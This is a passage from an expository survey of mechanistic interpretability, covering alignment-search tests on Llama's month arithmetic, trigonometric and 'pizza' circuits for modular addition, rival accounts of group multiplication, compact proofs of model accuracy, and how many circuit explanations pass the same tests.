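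When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. Their main tests also used held-out sentences, but the names in them had appeared in training. Catching an overfitted map therefore requires test inputs with new values of whatever the algorithm handles, such as names, because new combinations of old values may not be enough.

The reasons for restricting the map are mostly practical. A rotation can't compute an exclusive-or or look up a name, so if swaps inside a rotated subspace work, the network must have done more of the computation itself. Later layers of a transformer also read the residual stream through linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, and compare the problem to the old dispute over linear and non-linear probes. They recommend linear maps where there is reason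 to expect linear variables. Using a rotation isn't a complete safeguard, because even then the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, because some recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no rotation can separate. So, as with a failed linear probe, a failure with linear maps is only weak evidence against the candidate algorithm.

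A result from October 2026 helps to locate the danger. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from an abstraction in which each concept already has its own block of coordinates. They ask which changes of coordinates are certain to preserve every abstraction of this kind. The answer is any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, together with a reordering of the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. For example, take two binary variables x₁ and x₂ and replace them with

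y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

Setting x₁ to 0 now means making y₁ equal to y₂, so setting the first variable requires knowing the value of the second. Non-linearity is therefore safe within a block but risky between blocks. The theorem doesn't help with finding the blocks, which is the harder part in a trained network.

### How Llama adds months

Language models represent the months on a circle, so a model asked what month is six months after August could move six steps round the circle. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. In the study that identified the 28 addition neurons, Feucht and colleagues also used DAS to find out which method Llama-3.1-8B uses.

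The tests began with three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. For example, the source might be "six months after October" and the base "two months after April". If the swap copies only the starting month, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, DAS could swap either input at the last token with an IIA above 95%. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the IIA for the result reached 100% after layer 18. The layer's MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums gave almost the same pattern.

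This located the computation but didn't distinguish the two algorithms, because both combine the same inputs into the same month. The researchers needed a swap for which the algorithms predict different outputs, so they took activations from months questions and patched them into sums such as "a+b=", inside the subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. The patched model should answer "14" if the model had added, but if it had stepped round a circle of twelve months, nothing in the activation would represent 14.

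| Source question | Month | Predicted output if the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after August | February | 14 |
| One month after February | March | 3 |
| Seven months after August | March | 15 |

The patched model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same month but different sums led to different numbers. In the opposite direction, patching in an activation from "6+8=" made the model answer months questions with "February". Such patches succeeded about as often as the unpatched model answers months questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, at least 40% succeeded.

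The swaps also explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from wrongly answered questions into sums, the model output the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

These results are more convincing than a high IIA on a single task. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task, so nothing in the training rewarded changing a month into "14". A map that had only memorised its training pairs would be unlikely to produce that change. But the swaps succeeded only 40% to 60% of the time, so other mechanisms could be involved, and the unexplained extra 100 shows that the swap doesn't transfer the number intact. The researchers suspect that the model never represents the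 hundreds digit for months, where the totals are always small.

### Inputs on which a candidate holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the candidate is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs that the network gets right, find a candidate alignment, and test swaps between pairs of inputs. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted results, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

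They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate a logical formula,

o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ says whether two tokens match or differ. They started with a deliberately crude candidate whose only variable was the answer, o₅. DAS found an almost perfect alignment at the last position, as one would expect, but also an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier one. Grouping the inputs revealed why. In one group, "o₁ AND o₂" was always false, so the answer was simply o₃. In the other group it was always true.

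The earlier position apparently held o₃, which we can check against the score. If each of the three conditions is true half the time, independently, "o₁ AND o₂" is true a quarter of the time. Copying o₃ then gives a different output from copying o₅ only if the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ in "o₁ AND o₂". This has probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/16, so the expected IIA is 13/16, or 0.81.

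Li and colleagues then added "o₁ AND o₂" to the candidate as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. DAS located it almost perfectly at one position and partially at an earlier one, and splitting the inputs again revealed o₁. They had now recovered the full set of steps from a candidate that started with none. High scores within groups still need careful interpretation, because sorting inputs by whether the swaps worked is bound to raise them. When "o₁ AND o₂" is true, the answer is always "true", so swaps within that group succeed whatever the position holds. The stronger evidence is that a classifier could predict which group an unseen input belonged to from the truth of o₁, o₂ and o₃.

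### Finding the place to swap

DAS has to learn a separate rotation for every place a researcher wants to test, and a language model has many layers and token positions. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, narrow the search. They swap each variable in the algorithm over a set of input pairs and record how the output changes. They do the same for each candidate place in the network, then match the two sets of records.

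Suppose that over three pairs, swapping P changes the algorithm's output on the first two and swapping Q changes it on the last two. Their effects are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Patching place A in the network has effects of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), and patching place B has effects of (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The squared distance from P is 0.06 for A and 1.31 for B. The squared distance from Q is 1.66 for A and 0.11 for B. The best match is therefore P with A and Q with B.

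To match many variables to many places in the network, Chang and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. It matches all the variables at once, and it can spread one variable over several places and leave irrelevant places unmatched. They start with whole layers or token positions, then look inside the best ones for smaller groups of coordinates. They use a second set of input pairs to choose how many places to use and how strongly to intervene, and a third to measure the IIA.

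On a multiple-choice task from the MIB benchmark, with the model Gemma-2-2B, swaps found this way came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS without learning any rotation. When Chang and colleagues used the matches to decide where to run DAS, accuracy stayed close to that of the full search and the running time fell about twentyfold. On four-bit binary addition, where one of the variables to find is the carry, a guided search matched full DAS and took about 28% as long. The shorter running time makes it practical to test more candidate algorithms on the same network. But each test still uses DAS, and a dormant path can produce a matching effect as easily as a path the network normally uses.

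## Confirming the algorithm in the weights: modular addition

Swapping variables shows that a network's activations behave as a candidate algorithm predicts, but it doesn't explain how the weights produce that behaviour. Researchers have traced an algorithm into the weights most fully in small networks trained on modular addition. The task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on all of them.

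### The trigonometric algorithm

The candidate algorithm places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 round a circle, like the clock dials in the earlier accounts of addition. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb). Products of these values give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

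sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

As on the dials, going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

If p is prime, this is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the output weights can store them.

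If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The cosine formula gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the score of every answer for each of the three possible frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
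| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 − cos(2π/7), or about 0.38, higher than the runner-up. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding all three widens the gap to 3.5.

For p = 113, a single frequency leaves a gap of only about 0.0015 between the scores of the right answer and the runner-up. Making the right answer 100 times as likely as the runner-up takes a gap of ln 100, or about 4.6, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That requires large weights, which training usually penalises. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, weighted equally, the gap is about 2.4, so the network only has to double its scores.

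### Reading the frequencies from the weights

Those five frequencies come from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. It soon got every training pair right, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

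Their main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a list x₀, x₁, …, x₁₁₂, the amounts of cosine and sine at frequency k are

Aₖ = (2/p) Σₜ xₜ cos(2πkt/p) and Bₖ = (2/p) Σₜ xₜ sin(2πkt/p)

There are 56 frequencies to check, because frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same waves. A list of random numbers would contain all 56 to some degree. Nanda and colleagues found only six non-negligible frequencies in the embedding weights, which turn each input number into a vector, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

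Multiplying together the two sets of weights between the MLP neurons and the output gives a table of each neuron's direct effect on each answer's score. The cosines and sines of the five frequencies reproduced this table with an error under 0.55% of its size. The MLP layer therefore affects the scores almost entirely through ten directions in its activations, one for each cosine and sine.

To find out what the network puts there, Nanda and colleagues ran all the inputs and measured the activations along each direction. For the cosine at k = 14, the two largest terms were

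44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The coefficients are nearly equal, so this is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires. That term explained 93.2% of the variance along the direction, and the matching terms for the other nine directions explained between 93.5% and 98.2%.

Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these parts. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. Giving every possible answer equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73.

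| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, so the neurons' other contributions were slightly harmful.

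Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training, measuring how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. The network first memorised its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built up the trigonometric algorithm while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the penalty on weights removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking. But the measures require knowing the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

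The network settled on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 during training, without anyone specifying them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that in a simpler two-layer network, each neuron's random starting weights determine the frequency it ends up with.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can add angles in a different way. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they called the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. This network started from the average of the two points on the circle:

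½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. The average therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and the network only has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza, because the slice of the circle that contains the average determines the answer. It gives answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

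The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs, so it can be used to tell the two algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle from the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75.4%. The embeddings alone would not have been enough to tell the algorithms apart, because both networks arrange the numbers in circles.

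The pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. If k = 1 and a and b differ by 29, the extra factor is only about 0.03. Other frequencies compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got every sum right with three.

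Neither group had explained how ReLU neurons carry out the non-linear step. A small example shows how they can double an angle s. Let four neurons compute the ReLU of cos s, −cos s, sin s and −sin s. Add the values of the two cosine neurons and subtract those of the two sine neurons, and the result is

|cos s| − |sin s|

This equals cos 2s at 0°, 45° and 90°, and roughly approximates it in between. At 30° it gives 0.37, while cos 60° is 0.5. Adding neurons at intermediate angles improves the approximation.

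Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found this arrangement in trained pizza networks. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with its own shift φ round the circle, and its output weights have a shift of almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral over all shifts,

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

where s = w(a + b)/2, so the right-hand side is the required score. The pattern held in another 150 networks. Yip and colleagues also found that pizza networks use a second frequency, twice the main one, to compensate for nearly opposite inputs. This explained why such networks' scores can look more like a clock's than the pizza formula predicts.

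*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network constructed with cosine weights, random input shifts and matching output shifts gives the correct sum with a probability that tends to 1 as neurons are added. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that nearly matches the theoretical pattern in a transformer trained on a larger task, looking up variables and then adding them.

### Rival accounts of group multiplication

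Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that always gives another element and that can be undone. Another example is applying one rearrangement of five items and then a second. There are 120 such rearrangements, and the order of the two can change the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It turns each element a into a matrix ρ(a), multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives answer c the score

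trace[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹]

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. When c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the product ρ(a)ρ(b) for one of them from the MLP activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Networks with different random starting weights learned different families.

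Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest family, where each matrix is 1 or −1. Instead, most neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "those that move the item in place 5 to place 1".

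In one of their examples, a neuron helps determine whether the combined rearrangement belongs to that class. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the item in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the item in place j to place 1. The item gets from place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from one input and 6 − 2j from the other, so its value is ReLU(2(i − j)), which is positive when i > j. A second neuron with the signs reversed is positive when i < j, so both are zero only when i = j. The network can identify the whole rearrangement by combining such tests for all 25 pairs of places.

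If the coset account is right, replacing each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value should help, because one neuron could then detect both cases. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, accuracy was 100% and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement, and that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. Both groups studied the same kind of network and supported their explanations with interventions.

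### One template for several circuits

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and only one number in the range is in both cosets.

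A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into factors in this way. But a neuron with frequency k is positive only on part of its circle, so it still picks out a group of numbers that are close together on the circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. In the p = 7 example, the neighbours of 2 on the circle for k = 2 are 5 and 6. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one supported by all the frequencies.

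They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds the cosine scores of m randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus n, the right answer wins by more than δm with probability at least ρ (here a number, not a matrix) whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this requires six frequencies, rising to nine for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings is an exception, because it learns every frequency. Adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

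The proposal reconciles the earlier accounts by leaving out the details they disagree on. Clocks and pizzas make different errors when a circle is removed, so predicting those errors requires the more detailed descriptions. McCracken and colleagues also suggest that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements.

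### Proof as a test of an explanation

If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help someone prove, without running every input, that the network gets the right answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that computes a number from the network's weights, and prove that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A good explanation should make the number close to the true accuracy (a tight guarantee) and let the program compute it in few operations (a short proof).

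The networks output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that an attention head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The proof uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible instead of zeros or averages. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

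| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (runs all 16.8 million inputs) | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| The network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| The full explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The full explanation gives the shortest of these proofs, but its guarantee is loose because it treats small, irregular parts of the weights as noise. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

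Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the test to the dispute about rearrangements after finding structure that was missing from both earlier accounts. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and the matrices only swap these vectors among themselves. For five items, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Weights of this kind fit both earlier descriptions, but the new account also specifies how the neurons work together.

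To turn this into a proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the difference between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. The idealised network has the same lead on every input, so running it once is enough to find the lead.

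Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many lacked part of the structure that the explanation requires, so they had used the failed proofs to find networks they didn't yet understand.

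Interventions had been less able to distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results went in the same direction as before. They acknowledge that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because some of the choices they made in translating the informal account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A tight guarantee from a short proof is much stronger evidence in favour of an explanation.

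Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their account of the pizza algorithm. They used the neurons' shifts and weights to bound the error of the integral approximation, without running the MLP on every pair of inputs. Earlier researchers could check this step only by running every pair.

### Why the proofs have stayed with small networks

Worst-case errors add up much faster than typical ones. If 100 small parts of a network can each change a score by 0.1 in either direction, a proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for a change of 10. If the signs were random, the total would usually be around 1. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem when they simplified four matrices separately in a network with a single attention head. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They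 suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

A proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer. A formula provides one for addition, but no such formula exists for a good summary or a helpful reply. The analysis takes a lot of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, though language models that read weights may reduce it.

Even tiny networks can be hard to explain fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights and biases, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32. ARC's researchers have replaced the guarantee with a less demanding target, which is to estimate a network's loss from its weights, without running sample inputs, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. In *Miniature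 mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still called this target "surprisingly difficult" for networks with only dozens to hundreds of parameters.

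## How many different explanations pass the same tests

The two accounts of how networks combine rearrangements contradicted each other, but interventions seemed to support both. Méloux and colleagues examined how common this is, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which computes XOR without errors. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that still got every answer right, which they called perfect.

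They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit. Working layer by layer, they looked for a logic gate to describe each neuron and a boundary between the activations that mean 0 and those that mean 1. Each gate had to be consistent with the activations on every input. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits.

A smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let

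h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(1.5a + 1.5b − 1), output = 2h₁ − 2h₂

and count an output above 0.5 as 1.

| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each hidden unit takes three values, so the boundary between false and true can go in two places. If it is at 0.5, h₁ means "at least one input is on" (OR), and if it is at 1.5, h₁ means "both are on" (AND). The same choice exists for h₂. The output is 1 when OR is true and AND is false, so we can call h₁ OR and h₂ AND, or the other way round, and either interpretation is consistent on every input. Calling both units OR fails because they would then have the same values when one input is on as when both are, but the output differs between those cases.

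Swapping activations distinguishes the two interpretations. If we copy h₁ from (1,1) into a run on (0,1), the output becomes 4 − 1 = 3, which counts as 1. This is correct if h₁ is OR, because OR is true on both inputs. If h₁ is AND, the output should be 0, because the swap changes AND from false to true. Consistency is therefore a weaker test than interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a trained circuit that has the same ambiguity. In half of them, one neuron is NAND and another is NOR, and in the other half the two are reversed.

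Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for where the network might implement them. They took two algorithms for XOR, tried every assignment of their variables to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 1. Even with this stronger test, 159 perfect mappings remained after they dropped any that a broader one already covered, including some for each algorithm.

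The totals make the explanations seem to conflict more than they do. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 of their XOR formulas on a second XOR network of the same size, and four had perfect mappings.

| Formula | Perfect mappings |
|---|---|
| NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b) | 2 |
| NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 2 |
| NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) AND (a OR b) | 4 |
| NOT (((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) OR NOT (a OR b)) | 4 |

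The upper two formulas are the same calculation with the negations in different places. The lower two add a step that changes nothing, since XOR can only be true when OR is. In all four, the network computes AND and OR, and none of them uses "a alone" or "b alone". The main questions the tests left open are where each variable is located and whether the network takes a redundant step.

### What changes the counts

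Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts on many small networks trained on various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The interpretation counts are underestimates because they tested only the sparser circuits, as listing every circuit would have taken too long.

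Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, but beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. The counts probably fell because a network trained on more gates has fewer spare neurons, which provide alternative places for the same variable.

Better training did not eliminate the competing explanations. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings for each. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

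Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of 3 and one output. They couldn't list the circuits of the whole network, so they treated its small last layers as a separate network and found 3,209 valid circuits in it. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This extends the result about circuits to real images, but they didn't count the algorithms that fit this network.

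### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for a copying task. The model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, some filler and then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, and from a mixture of all four, which gave five conditions with the same task. They ran the search algorithm ACDC three times per condition, in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

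In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared about 39% of their combined connections on average, compared with about 37% for two circuits from different bands. So most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample, and word frequency added little.

The researchers then tested whether connections found for only one band helped that band's words more than others. They added these connections to the ones common to all five conditions. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band's words and by 73.3 points on other words. Connections that seemed to specialise in rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

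A control experiment shows that these tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to use one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablation confirmed that six of the networks relied on attention heads for copying and on MLPs for the table. In those networks, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule.

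Swapping activations between bands also worked, with an IIA of at least 0.94 in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps replaced the whole residual stream at the last token and worked best in late layers, where the stream may already hold the answer.

For copying, then, the circuits differ mainly in which parts they include. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that one model can contain several nearly separate mechanisms for the same task. They trained a mask to select connections in GPT-2 that could do the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero. They then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing those connections. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined. Each circuit scored the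 right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Removing either circuit left the model at about chance, even though most of the other remained.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that such alternatives coexist in normal operation rather than serving as backups that respond to damage. Training a mask favors connections that can do the task, whether or not the full model uses them for it, and setting everything else to zero creates conditions that never occur in normal use. Some of the circuits may function only under the conditions created by the search, like the dormant paths that DAS can find.

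Circuits can also have similar accuracy without being interchangeable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of defensible settings, including objectives, ablation rules, measures and thresholds. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale also compared which sentences each circuit got right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 1 means two circuits always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies.

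That figure partly reflects poor circuits. The smallest ones got about 51% of sentences right, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so there was no shared skill to detect. But kappa was no higher than 0.047 at any size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so the better circuits made their few errors on different sentences. The copying circuits all came from one search method with one ablation rule, and nearly all kept most of the model's accuracy. Their agreement therefore doesn't imply that circuits found with other settings would agree.

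How many explanations pass also depends on how easily the model's answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 on this and similar questions. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

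Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split means little. The pattern is still plausible, because many different small changes can overturn a narrow lead. When the lead is narrow, the number of sufficient groups is therefore better evidence of the lead's size than of the mechanism.

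### When two explanations count as one

The number of different explanations depends on which differences matter. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks could carry out the algorithms they describe.

Under this rule, the upper two XOR formulas in the table above are one explanation if the alignment map may swap 0 and 1, because any neuron that serves as "a AND b" in one formula serves as its negation in the other. The formulas with the redundant step are a different explanation. The OR-NAND network implements the short formula but not the longer ones, because no part of it holds XOR before the output.

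Under this rule, algorithms can also differ by degrees. Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two algorithms' sets of implementations by finding how far each implementation is from the nearest one in the other set, then taking the largest of these distances. If one algorithm's implementations lay at 1 and 2 on a line and another's at 2 and 5, the distance would be 3, because the implementation at 5 is 3 away from the nearest one in the other set, at 2.

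In practice nobody can collect all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their method, Congruity, compares two networks without requiring anyone to know either algorithm:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. These should share its algorithm.
2. Check whether each network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
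3. Repeat for n rounds, with two comparisons per round, and let s be the number of times the answer is yes.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives about 10 yeses out of 20 over 10 rounds and a congruity near 1. If they use different algorithms, a network's own variant should always be closer, which gives 20 yeses and a congruity of 0.

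Sun and Toneva measured congruity between transformers designed to run known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

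They then compared language models on the indirect-object task, where earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger model in the same family.

But making the variants requires knowing which parts don't matter, and for the language models Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to identify them. If many circuits pass the same tests, the choice of circuit could change the score. Sun and Toneva also explicitly define equivalence relative to a chosen class of alignment maps and level of detail. If the maps are unrestricted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies and all explanations of a task count as equivalent.

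### Choosing the simplest explanation

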